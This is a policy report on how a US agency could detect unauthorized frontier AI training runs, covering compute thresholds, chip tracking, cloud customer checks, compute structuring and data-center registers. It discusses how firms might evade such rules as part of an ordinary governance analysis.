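# Finding unauthorized frontier AI training runs inside the United States

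## What a government would be looking for

Under a state monopoly on frontier AI, only a government project may legally train the most capable models of the day. As of December 2026, the United States has neither such a monopoly nor such a project. If Congress created both, private AI companies could still own data centers, run the models they had already built and train small new ones, but they could not lawfully build a rival to the government's model. Some agency would have to find any firm that tried. It would be looking for weeks or months of arithmetic on thousands of chips, in a country where many chips of the same kind do lawful work around the clock.

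### The proposal and the state of policy

The best-known official proposal for a government project comes from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Its top recommendation in November 2024, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match or exceed people across all cognitive domains. Axios (2025) attributed the proposal to a bipartisan appetite to outcompete China, and reported that neither the Trump administration nor Congress intended to regulate the industry much.

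The recommendation is about funding a project. A monopoly would also need a law forbidding everyone else to compete. The nuclear precedent eventually included such a law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave the federal government ownership of the country's fissile material. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. For detection, the analogy is weak in one respect, because hardly any private businesses needed plutonium in 1946, whereas thousands now use AI chips.

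Outside government, the idea has supporters on the left and a few partial supporters in the industry. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the state to expropriate the AI companies, which would remove most of the likely rivals instead of policing them. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, OpenAI head Sam Altman said in early 2026 that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he did not think this likely on the current trajectory. Adam Thierer argues against any such control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

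Federal policy currently relies mainly on voluntary cooperation instead. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a framework for frontier models that companies may choose whether to join (Greenberg Traurig, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models (The Standard, *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*). When the White House presented a further order and an industry accord on 29 September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). In October, the administration announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Fortune, *Trump names national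 intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Most recently, on 3 December, officials met the accord's signers, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

The Justice Department announced a task force on 5 November to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving advanced AI, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The task force's stated target is misuse of the technology, and no federal statute makes it a crime to train a large model.

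Congress may change that, though probably not soon. Democrats won both chambers in November, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The pending bill closest to the prohibition half of a monopoly is the one Sanders and Casar summarize in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The Standard reports that the House version would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning a system above 10^25 operations until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place, and that reckless violations of certain provisions could bring up to 20 years in prison. The bill is still in committee, and Sanders intends to revive it in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities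 And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says that divided government leaves the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain. The sponsors' summary includes no government project, so the bill would create a ban rather than a monopoly, but its enforcers would face the same search.

### Training, inference and the units of size

A training run is the computation that produces a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Specialized chips process a large body of data and adjust the parameters slightly after each batch. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early design for monitoring AI chips, describes hundreds or thousands of these chips working together for weeks or months and making thousands or millions of adjustments. The chips have to exchange results after each adjustment, so developers link them with very fast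 connections into a cluster, a set of chips that can work on one task.

Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. It uses the same chips as training, but they need to exchange far less data. Once a training run ends, anyone who holds the finished parameters can copy them undetectably and run the model on consumer hardware, as Shavit points out. The large physical footprint exists only during the run, so an agency that arrives later must rely on records and witnesses, and by then copies of the model may be in several places.

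The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it performs, counted in FLOP. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. Because chips differ widely in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of a single Nvidia H100, a data-center chip that went on sale in 2022.

FLOP is an imperfect measure of the rival model's capability, which is presumably what the law would be meant to limit. Better algorithms and data let developers get more capability out of the same number of FLOP each year, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A fixed legal limit therefore misses more of the capable models over time unless someone keeps lowering it. The House bill would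 have the head of the new department adjust its threshold annually, and each reduction would mean the government had to look for smaller training runs.

### From FLOP to chips to megawatts

How large an object is an illegal run? The conversion takes one line:

chips needed = total FLOP ÷ (chip speed × utilization × duration in seconds)

An H100 performs at most about 10^15 FLOP per second. In a real run the chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so 40% of that speed is a reasonable working figure. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip therefore contributes 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million, or about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP. Dividing the run's total FLOP by that number gives the number of chips. Each chip, with its share of servers, networking and cooling, draws 1.2 kilowatts, about as much as an average American home draws over the year. Multiplying that by the number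 of chips gives the electrical load. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s in 2025 at about $500,000, or some $31,000 each, and the last column below uses that figure.

| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s needed for 100 days | Electrical load | Purchase price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 | 145,000 | 174 MW | $4.5 billion |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 35 MW | $900 million |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 3.5 MW | $90 million |
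| 10^24 | 290 | 0.35 MW | $9 million |

The top row stands in for a frontier run. No public estimate exists for the closed models of 2026, whose developers keep the parameters and training details private, and the real figures may well be higher. The second row is the size at which the 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report. The third is the threshold in the House bill. The fourth is the level above which Scher and colleagues would prohibit training. They acknowledge that it is only slightly below models that were near the frontier when they wrote, and cite about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. On the assumptions above, a run of that size would take 1,160 chips and 1.4 megawatts.

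The target of a search ranges from an industrial complex in the first row to something that would fit in a rented hall in the last. Whether a government could find an unauthorized run depends heavily on which row the law specifies, and people sometimes disagree about detection only because they have different rows in mind.

The table's figures are accurate to within a factor of two or three, and most of the error favors the violator. Newer chips are faster than the H100. A chip twice as fast halves the number needed, and it also reduces the electrical load if it draws less than twice the power. This would not affect a register that counts H100-equivalents, but it makes searching by power draw harder with each generation of hardware. Developers can also compute with shorter, less precise numbers, which roughly doubles the speed of an H100. The House bill closes one gap by counting integer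 as well as floating-point operations.

A violator can also make a run less conspicuous by spreading it over more time. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs 14,500 chips and 17 megawatts if it takes 200 days, but about 7,900 chips and under 10 megawatts if it takes a full year. The total energy is the same, but nobody outside the building can see the total, and a smaller load is easier to explain. The drawback is that the model is finished later, when the field has advanced. A firm that wants to beat the government's project can't extend its run very far, while one that wants a useful model of its own may accept the delay.

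Some bills set their thresholds in dollars. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, applies to systems that take over $100 million of computing to train at US cloud prices and also earn their operators at least $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). At an illustrative price of $2 per H100 per hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. The earnings test makes sense for a bill about products on the market, but it would not help catch a secret run, which has no customers yet.

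### Three ways to hide a run

A firm that meant to train above the limit would have to get the chips from somewhere, and there are three basic arrangements.

In the first case, the violator rents its chips from a cloud company, which owns the data center and knows how many chips each account uses and for how long. The government would need to know whether the cloud company would notice the run and whether it would report it. The obvious way for the violator to avoid being reported is compute structuring, which means splitting the run over several accounts or providers so that each part stays below the reporting limit. Ten providers supplying 2,900 chips each would be enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP, if the violator could make the parts work together across the distance between them.

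A second possibility is that the firm owns the chips and keeps the site secret. No cloud company is involved, and there is no declaration to check. The agency can still look for traces that any such site leaves, such as the sale of the chips, the 35 megawatts of power it buys or generates by burning gas, and the heat it gives off. The agency does not know where to look, but finding an undeclared building full of AI chips would give it most of its case.

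In the third arrangement, the owner declares the site and the government knows its address, chips and power supply, but the computation is forbidden. An AI company with 145,000 H100s for serving its customers could set aside a fifth of them and complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. The site would look the same from outside. Shavit observed that training a harmful model takes the same hardware as training a beneficial one and differs at most in code and data. A state monopoly makes that problem somewhat easier, because only the size of a private run would matter, not its purpose. But the agency would still have to distinguish one large forbidden run from many small permitted ones, and both from inference.

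Each arrangement leaves its evidence with different people. Cloud records won't help a government find a secret site, and satellite pictures won't show whether a declared site is running unauthorized training. The arrangements can also be combined, as when a cloud company colludes with its customer or a declared site holds more chips than its owner admitted.

### Police powers and treaty inspections

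Much of the technical work on detecting training runs assumes a treaty between states that distrust each other. Scher and colleagues have the United States and China in mind, and would outlaw any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP on the assumptions above, so the groups of chips that escape monitoring would be too slow to matter. To find existing chips, they list supply-chain tracking, mandatory reporting, intelligence work, power monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which inspectors demand access to a suspected site. Even in their scheme, domestic police would help locate the chips.

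Shavit uses the same model for verification between states and within a state. A verifier wants to know whether a prover has kept the rules, and the prover is a "covert adversary", which will cheat only if it can still appear compliant. Between states, inspection requires consent, so the inspected state must get something in return. In his example, Russia accepted random American inspections of its missiles in exchange for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits. Within a state, the regulator can impose civil and criminal penalties and require firms to keep records that prove their compliance, as banks do for financial transactions.

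A government watching firms on its own territory has legal powers and sources of information that a treaty inspector has only if the inspected state grants them. It can subpoena documents and testimony from the suspect and from third parties such as the landlord, the bank, and the company that installed the cooling. State regulators already oversee most of the utilities that would supply a load of tens of megawatts. The main sellers of chips and computing time, Nvidia and the largest cloud companies, are American firms, so a statute could cover them. It could also cover the engineers. A run of this size takes a good number of them, and any one could disclose it.

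The opponent is also weaker. Shavit wanted a system that would withstand a hostile government's hackers, with tamper-resistant logging on the chips themselves. A private firm in the United States ordinarily has no intelligence service to help it and is subject to US law, so its assets can be seized and its officers prosecuted. Cheaper measures that would fail abroad may therefore be enough here.

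In two ways, however, the search would be harder than enforcing a treaty. First, the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would move nearly all AI chips into monitored buildings. A state monopoly that left the private industry in business would leave the chips where they are, so the agency would have to find one unauthorized run among a very large number of data centers that have lawful reasons to use a lot of electricity. Second, a state may give up the privacy of its own facilities, but the Constitution would still protect an American company against unreasonable searches. A prosecutor would also need evidence that will stand up in court, while a diplomat could act on a strong suspicion.

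## Three views of whether it could be found

People who have studied this kind of search disagree about how much of it could succeed and whether a government should attempt it. A state monopoly would change some of their conclusions.

### Large runs leave large traces

Shavit made the optimistic case in 2023. As a chain of premises it goes like this:

1. The most capable models come from the largest training runs.
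2. A run of that size needs a great many specialized data-center chips, because ordinary hardware would waste too much computation.
3. Few factories can make such chips, so governments can count them at the source and record who buys them.
4. The buyers are mostly data-center operators, which are big enough to keep records and receive inspectors.
5. An inspector who can examine any chip on the list needs to catch only one of those that took part.

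Shavit treats the first premise as uncertain, and machine-learning researchers disagree about it. On the third premise, he counted fewer than two dozen plants worldwide in 2023 that could make sufficiently advanced chips. Regulators would track each chip from the plant through packaging to its final owner, and record that owner in a directory. If a chip disappeared on the way, its last holder would be responsible.

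The fifth premise depends on a design that Shavit worked out in some detail. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would save a fingerprint of whatever part of a model was in the chip's memory. The owner would keep a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector who found a fingerprint would ask for the matching record and have short stretches of the training repeated to check that the record was genuine.

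Sampling works well when the run is large. Suppose a company with 100,000 H100s reaches a legal limit of 10^25 FLOP in a training run, then uses another 10^25 FLOP over the next 30 days. At full speed, the excess takes about 3,900 chips, or 3.9% of the total. If each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, 95% of those chips will hold at least one by the end of the month, so a chip picked at random has a 3.7% chance of holding evidence of the run. The chance that *n* inspected chips all lack such evidence is (1 − 0.037)^*n*, so about 62 inspections give a 90% chance of detection. If the company doubled a limit of 10^26 FLOP in the same time, five inspections a month would give the same chance, while a limit of 10^24 would require about 630.

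These numbers depend on every chip being on the list and having the right firmware. Shavit conceded that many of the hundreds of thousands of chips already sold lacked the necessary security features, and that governments might not even be able to locate them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes overlapping checks to cover gaps of this kind. It describes six largely independent ways to check how someone is using thousands of chips. Three rely on hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. If three independent methods each missed half of all violations, together they would miss only one in eight. The methods would not be fully independent,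 though, because a small and loyal team would weaken all those that depend on someone talking.

Much of the equipment is also unfinished. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress, while the methods that rely on people need relatively little preparation. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often substitute for immature technology. They thought that secure chips that report their own location were at least two years away, but that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Rival states need unusual political will to grant each other this access, whereas Congress could require it of American firms by law. Scher and Thiergart also expect companies to be easier to watch than states, partly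 because companies obey the law more often.

### Hidden capacity as the weak point

A sensible violator will choose the method of cheating least likely to be detected, so, as Baker and colleagues point out, a monitoring system is about as good as its weakest part. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) look for that part in *How to Catch a GPU*.

They start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break the rules must be under control, and divide the job into three tasks: preventing misuse of monitored sites, preventing anyone from acquiring new chips outside the system, and detecting hidden capacity, meaning chips that already exist in places the government doesn't know about. For each task they look for an enforcement breaking point, the size of run or cluster below which a measure stops working. A satellite search will have a breaking point at some number of chips, but a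 camera inside a server hall may not have one.

They find no point at which oversight of monitored sites would fail. Inspectors can check every chip, so in principle oversight works however few chips a forbidden run needs, although enforcement costs more as more firms become able to break the rules. If doubts remain, the authorities can cut the power. Controls on new chips are almost as robust. TSMC fabricates nearly all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. A secret chip factory may become feasible once simpler chips are good enough for a forbidden run, but it would still be easier to find than the clusters it supplied.

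Hidden capacity has no comparable fallback, because nobody can switch off a machine they haven't found. A smaller site also leaves weaker clues. It employs fewer people who might talk, its cooling equipment looks like a hotel's or a supermarket's, and more ordinary customers use as much electricity as it does. Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to get much harder below roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, even if the owner makes no effort to hide.

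Meanwhile, better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed to train a given model, by about threefold each year according to an estimate cited by Scher and Thiergart. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later. A government that could find every relevant site in one year might miss most of them a few years later and be monitoring only the capacity that firms had chosen to declare.

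This last step assumes that the law targets a fixed level of capability. Better algorithms also help whoever has the most chips, as Scher and Thiergart note, so the largest runs may keep producing the best models. If Congress wanted only to keep the government's model ahead of every private one, it could let the legal limit rise with the frontier, and the agency would always be looking for large sites. If Congress wanted to keep a particular capability, such as help with designing weapons, out of private hands, it would have to lower the limit repeatedly, and the agency would face the full problem that Koopmanschap and Barten describe.

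One response is to track chips instead of searching for buildings. Scher and Thiergart give three reasons. A violator could spread a run over several sites, each too small to stand out. Most data centers contain no AI chips, so an inspector who visited them all would waste most of the trips and end up counting chips anyway. And the chips pass through a few factories, where governments can start counting them. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that with complete control of new chips, governments would need only one search for hidden capacity, covering what existed when the rules took effect. In the United States that would include all chips private owners had bought by then. Scher and Thiergart recommend watching both chips and data centers, but they concede that watching data centers alone may be enough for domestic regulation.

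Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal and commercial obstacles out of their analysis, and inside the United States these could change which cases are hardest. Their confidence about monitored sites depends on inspectors having continuous access and, as a last resort, on complete shutdown. The government could hardly shut down a major cloud company because auditors had doubts about a tenth of its chips. Hidden sites may be easier to find at home, where the government can issue subpoenas, so a forbidden run inside a known data center might be the harder case for an American agency.

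### The price of looking

Even if monitoring worked, a government might have good reasons not to use it. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025, *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*) notes that cloud companies already record how much computing each customer uses and who pays for it. Those records don't show what the customer was computing. Finding that out requires looking at the code, the data or the model, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell services that prevent even their own staff from looking. Customers can hold their own encryption keys, and they can use confidential computing, in which the hardware shields data from the cloud company while the chips are processing it.

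A rule requiring cloud companies to know what their customers were training would therefore force them to build a way into their customers' protected work. That would expose every customer who relied on the protection, nearly all of them innocent. A determined violator could still encrypt the work independently or split it into pieces too small to attract attention.

The industry has fought similar demands before. Lu recounts that in 2016 Apple resisted a court order to write software that would bypass the security of a shooter's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone by other means, and the court never settled the question.

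Lu's main example is a rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024. It would have required cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential uses in cyberattacks, which meant judging what a model could do. Enforcing a state monopoly would not require that judgment, and usage records would help a lot in establishing the size of a run. If a customer used fewer chip-hours than a forbidden run would take, the provider could rule out such a run on its own service without inspecting the customer's files. But a company that serves a popular chatbot may use many times that number of chip-hours for lawful inference. Usage records could not show whether such a company had also carried out a forbidden run, so there would again be pressure to inspect its files.

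Lu accepts some monitoring. She thinks the government could probably demand usage records but probably not encrypted content. She recommends narrow rules, though she acknowledges that the less regulators learn, the less useful the scheme becomes. Supporters of monitoring share some of her worries. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraint could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and centralize power. Shavit rules out, on ethical grounds, policing personal computers to catch small training runs.

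A state monopoly would create a conflict of interest that ordinary regulation lacks, because the government would run the only lawful frontier project while inspecting the companies most able to compete with it. Inspectors who examined a company's training code would see methods that the government's project might want, and even a false accusation could halt a rival's work for weeks. Baker and colleagues suggest safeguards that would help, such as having inspectors run tests on equipment that reveals little beyond whether a firm has complied, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. A private company would depend on Congress and the courts for these protections, since it would lack the bargaining power that two suspicious states have to insist on them.

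### Where they part

These writers disagree on five questions, one of which is whether intermediaries would notice anything. Shavit describes a trail through businesses that keep records for their own purposes, but a violator can hope that each business sees only part of it.

Another question is whether a government can count the sites and chips. Shavit's inspections work only for chips on the list, and Koopmanschap and Barten worry about chips missing from it. If American companies held a million H100s and the list missed 5% of them, those 50,000 chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months.

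The dispute over privacy depends largely on whether anyone can tell training from inference at a known site. Scher and Thiergart doubt that outside readings such as power draw would be enough against a state, though they are more hopeful if inspectors can temporarily see the code. If outside readings are enough to catch a private company, much of Lu's objection no longer applies, because nobody has to read customers' files. If they aren't, the government has to choose between enforcing the limit on large customers and respecting the privacy she defends.

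Shavit expects the models that matter most to keep needing large numbers of chips, while Koopmanschap and Barten expect the number needed to fall until the sites are too small to find. Both views could be right, depending on how small a dangerous run can be.

How much intrusion is acceptable is a political question that measurements alone won't settle. But measurements do affect how much intrusion the public would have to accept, because checking chip counts and electricity bills is much less intrusive than opening customers' files.

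## Would cloud companies notice an unauthorized customer?

A customer who placed one order for enough chips to do a large training run would be hard to overlook. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 29,000 H100s for 100 days, which is about 70 million chip-hours, or roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. A cloud company would have to set the machines aside in advance, and would presumably negotiate the price in person. But it wouldn't necessarily know what the customer was using the chips for, and a customer who wanted to stay unnoticed would split the rental into several orders.

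### What a customer check involves

Before opening an account, a cloud company doing a know-your-customer check collects and verifies the customer's name, address and means of payment, and establishes who owns or controls the customer. It then adds up the computing the customer buys, using records it already keeps for billing and fraud detection. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), these records cover chip types, network layout and power draw as well as chip-hours.

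Next, the company compares the running total with the legal limit. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes warnings at set fractions of the limit, which require no access to the customer's data or code. Finally, the company reports the customer or cuts it off. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* (Egan) argues that renting out computing allows more flexible and precise controls than exporting chips. A provider can withdraw access halfway through a run, but exported chips are hard to take back.

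Chip-hours give only an upper bound on FLOP unless the company also measures how close to full speed the chips run. A cautious company would assume full speed. It would then estimate that 29,000 H100s reach 10^26 FLOP after 40 days, although a run at 40% of full speed would be only two-fifths complete by then. Warnings set at 50% and 80% of that limit, for example, would come on days 20 and 32, leaving the authorities more than two months to act before the run finished. However, any customer who rented as many chips for lawful work would set off the same warnings.

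Cutting off the customer would stop the run but wouldn't destroy the half-trained model. Developers save intermediate versions, so the customer could take the latest one and continue elsewhere. An agency would therefore also want the provider to freeze the account's storage, and would want other providers to know about the customer.

### The rule proposed in 2024

The federal government came closest to requiring such checks in January 2024, with the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) ("KYC" is short for "know your customer"). The rule would have required every American cloud company to run a written customer identification program. For each foreign customer, the company would have had to collect contact and payment details and the internet addresses from which the customer connected, and keep them for at least two years after the account closed. It would also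 have had to identify beneficial owners, meaning anyone who exercised substantial control over the customer or held at least 25% of it. Five partners with 20% each would not have met the ownership threshold, but a partner who ran the business would still have counted as a beneficial owner.

Separately, if a provider had "knowledge" of a foreign customer's transaction that could result in the training of a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks, it had 15 days to report it. The report had to include the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and the type of chip. A company that found out about a 100-day run on day 50 could therefore have reported it as late as day 65.

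The rule uses the export regulations' definition of knowledge, which includes awareness of a high probability that something is true and lets officials infer that awareness from willful avoidance of the facts. A provider therefore couldn't have protected itself by refusing to look at an obvious case, but it could have missed an ordinary-looking account without breaking the reporting rule. To partly address this, the rule required providers to describe to the department the tools they used to detect such runs, and to update that description each year. This would have given officials some idea of which companies weren't trying to detect them.

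It was also unclear what providers had to recognize. ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* called the definition of a covered model somewhat circular and noted that its only explicit technical threshold was "at least tens of billions of parameters". The Commerce Department would have added more conditions later.

The rule would not have helped catch an American company training a rival to the government's model, however, because it exempted any account once the provider had verified that the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. The rule's penalties come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a law about foreign threats, so extending the checks to Americans would almost certainly require a new statute.

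Even the foreign version of the rule has made little progress, and it was still a proposal in March 2025. By then, as Lu notes, President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order behind the training reports, one of the two orders on which the rule relied. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found in May that the government had done little to stop Chinese companies from renting computing that they are not allowed to buy. A month later, *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, described the lack of oversight of cloud operations relevant to national security as a "glaring gap". So there is no record of how well the checks work. Ansari thinks the 2023 order showed that reporting by cloud companies can be administered, but adds that nobody has tested its accuracy against customers trying to evade it.

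California's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, was closer to what a monopoly would need. Whatever a customer's nationality, it would have required operators of large computing clusters to record who the customer was and why it wanted the computing, assess whether it intended to train a model above the bill's threshold, and be able to shut the work down. The threshold was based on the amount of computing, so operators wouldn't have had to judge whether a model might be useful for cyberattacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

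### Splitting a run into pieces

Any reporting limit gives customers a reason to stay just below it. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes three ways to do so. A violator can train in sequence, stopping before the limit and moving the partly trained model to a new account or provider. It can train in parallel, with several accounts each processing part of the data and exchanging updates. Or it can disguise the work, for instance by adding fake internet traffic so that training resembles inference. Seferis and Fist consider the sequential method the most practical because it changes the logistics but almost none of the technical work.

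Their detection method has two stages. The first checks each job's total operations, its operations per second, and the bandwidth between its machines. It classifies a job as training if the job exceeds the thresholds for all three, and as potential training if it exceeds any one of them. For a legal limit of 10^26 operations, they suggest a first-stage threshold of 10^24 total operations, so that a piece as small as a hundredth of the run is still flagged.

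The second stage collects a customer's suspicious jobs and adds together those that followed one another. It also adds together jobs that ran at the same time if they exchanged more than a set amount of data. If the combined total or speed is too high, someone inspects the customer.

Seferis and Fist rely mainly on a speed threshold, which is meant to make secret training too slow to be useful rather than impossible. They assume that a developer wants to finish within 18 months, and they set the threshold so that a run below it would take at least three years. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is the full speed of about 1,060 H100s. A customer using that many chips at a realistic 40% of full speed would need more than seven years. Splitting the run between accounts used one after another doesn't help, because each account would have to run at the same speed. They argue that disguise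 doesn't help either, since a violator can add fake activity but can't remove the computation that training needs.

They base these conclusions on assumptions and haven't tried the method on real cloud records. One assumption is that fewer than ten cloud companies can host a frontier run, which is plausible for the largest runs. But a run of 10^25 FLOP needs only 2,900 H100s, which a much smaller company could supply.

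The thresholds would also flag many lawful customers. Suppose American cloud companies rented out a million H100s. That would be enough for about 950 customers with 1,060 chips each at any one time, and every one of them would be due for inspection. If the legal limit were 10^24 FLOP, the same reasoning would put the threshold at 11 chips, and as many as 95,000 customers could cross it. Seferis and Fist accept unnecessary inspections to avoid missing a dangerous run, and expect the burden to be modest because few companies can afford frontier training. Inspecting several hundred large customers is manageable, at least if readings from the chips can quickly clear most of them, but inspecting tens of thousands would amount to supervising the whole industry.

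If a customer uses several providers, none of them can do the second stage alone. Each would have to send the customer's identity and the size, speed and timing of every large job to the other providers or to a central body. Seferis and Fist suggest replacing names with identifiers to protect privacy. But a customer's identifier would have to be the same at every provider, so somebody would have to keep a list linking identifiers to names. Providers would also have to record how much data their customers' machines exchanged with machines in other clouds. Internationally, governments would first have to agree on who received this information. In the United States, Congress could name a federal agency, and cloud companies would probably prefer that to revealing their largest customers to each other.

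A violator's best way to avoid detection is to use several identities, because the second stage adds up jobs by customer, and companies with different nominal owners look like different customers. For a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, a violator would need 28 such companies to keep each below 1,060 H100s, and each company would owe about $5 million for computing. An agency with subpoena power could trace the payments from these 28 unknown firms to a common source if something prompted it to investigate.

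Data traffic might prompt a cloud company to investigate. For a model with 500 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, one full exchange of updates is a terabyte. If the parts of the run exchanged updates after each of 100,000 adjustments, each part would send 100,000 terabytes in all. Researchers have trained small models in parallel with about 500 times less communication, which would reduce the total to 200 terabytes, or two a day over 100 days. Seferis and Fist argue that even a thousandfold reduction would leave detectable traffic, because a training run normally has no reason to send data outside and the exchanges would come at regular intervals. Two terabytes a day would look odd from a customer that claimed to run a text chatbot, but not from one that handled video.

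Seferis and Fist admit that the method fails in one case, when the parts of a run hardly need to communicate. A developer might train specialized parts of a model separately and combine them at the end. They doubted that this would soon work at the frontier, since the parallel experiments they cite involved models of at most a billion parameters on 32 chips. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are still far from the frontier, but the gap is smaller than Seferis and Fist assumed.

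### Whether the provider would want to know

All of this depends on the provider's cooperation, and the provider earns money from the customer it is supposed to report. A June 2025 analysis by RAND, a policy research organization, treats provider and customer as players in a game, each choosing a strategy in response to the other's. According to Ansari, RAND's researchers recommend combining measurements of computing with other approaches, such as checks on who the customer is and what it intends, which don't depend on a FLOP threshold. They also suggest a technical signal, the share of a chip's instructions that are multiply-accumulate operations, the basic arithmetic of neural networks.

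In a simple game of this kind, with invented but reasonable figures, suppose the finished model is worth $1 billion to the violator and the computing costs $140 million. If the only penalty for discovery is losing the model, the run is profitable on average as long as the chance of detection is below 86%. Adding a $1 billion fine lowers that threshold to 43%. A government that can impose heavy penalties can therefore deter violators with a much less reliable detection system.

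The provider could choose not to report this customer, from which it earns $42 million at a profit margin of 30%. Under the 2024 proposal, the maximum civil penalty for failing to report was the greater of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, so here it would be $280 million. A provider that cared only about money would keep quiet if it thought the chance of later discovery was below 15%. Willful violations could also have brought up to 20 years in prison, which executives would presumably weigh differently. The large cloud companies have a lot of other business to lose, so the temptation is greater for a small provider that depends on one or two big customers.

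### Runs outside a provider's view

A developer that owns its chips has no cloud provider to report it, and several of the firms most capable of a frontier run own many chips. Renting space for them in someone else's data center wouldn't necessarily change that. In an example from the 2024 proposal, an American company trains a model for a foreign client on machines in a third party's data center. The company has to report the training, but the example doesn't require the data center's owner to do so. If the company were deliberately evading the rules, the only party with a duty to report would be the one breaking them.

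Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, dominate a cloud market that *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) puts at $600 billion, and all three also build AI models. The paper proposes customer checks and devotes an appendix to the providers' conflicts across the AI industry. If one of these companies trained a forbidden model for itself, there would be no outside customer to identify. Auditors could subtract the chip-hours it had sold from the total its chips could supply, but the remainder would include all its lawful internal work as well as any forbidden run.

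On the other hand, a cloud company that had obeyed the law and given up its own frontier models would have a commercial reason to stop a customer from building one. A monopoly might make the big providers more willing to report customers than they are now, but no more willing to report their own violations.

Resellers, which rent computing in bulk and sell it on, make identification harder because the original provider sees only one large customer. The 2024 proposal would have made cloud companies responsible for their foreign resellers, which would have had to identify their own customers and pass on any training report within 15 days. A cloud company would have had to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that a reseller hadn't corrected its failings. American resellers would have counted as cloud companies, with the same kinds of duties. For a domestic ban, an agency could require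 every reseller to report how much each customer used, then check that the amounts added up to what the reseller had bought. A dishonest reseller could invent customers to fill the gap, but it would also have to fake their payments.

The violator might also rent from a data center abroad. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. They most likely avoid American clouds, it says, because the US government can gather intelligence more easily inside the United States. An American firm could go abroad for the same reason, but American courts would still have power over its managers and bank accounts.

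## Would a register of data centers be complete?

Customer checks miss developers that own their chips, so the government would have to require owners to declare their clusters. Under a register, anyone holding a cluster above a set size, the registration threshold, must declare its location and computing power. A firm that plans a forbidden run can leave its cluster off the register, so the register alone won't reveal it. The register becomes useful when somebody finds that cluster by other means.

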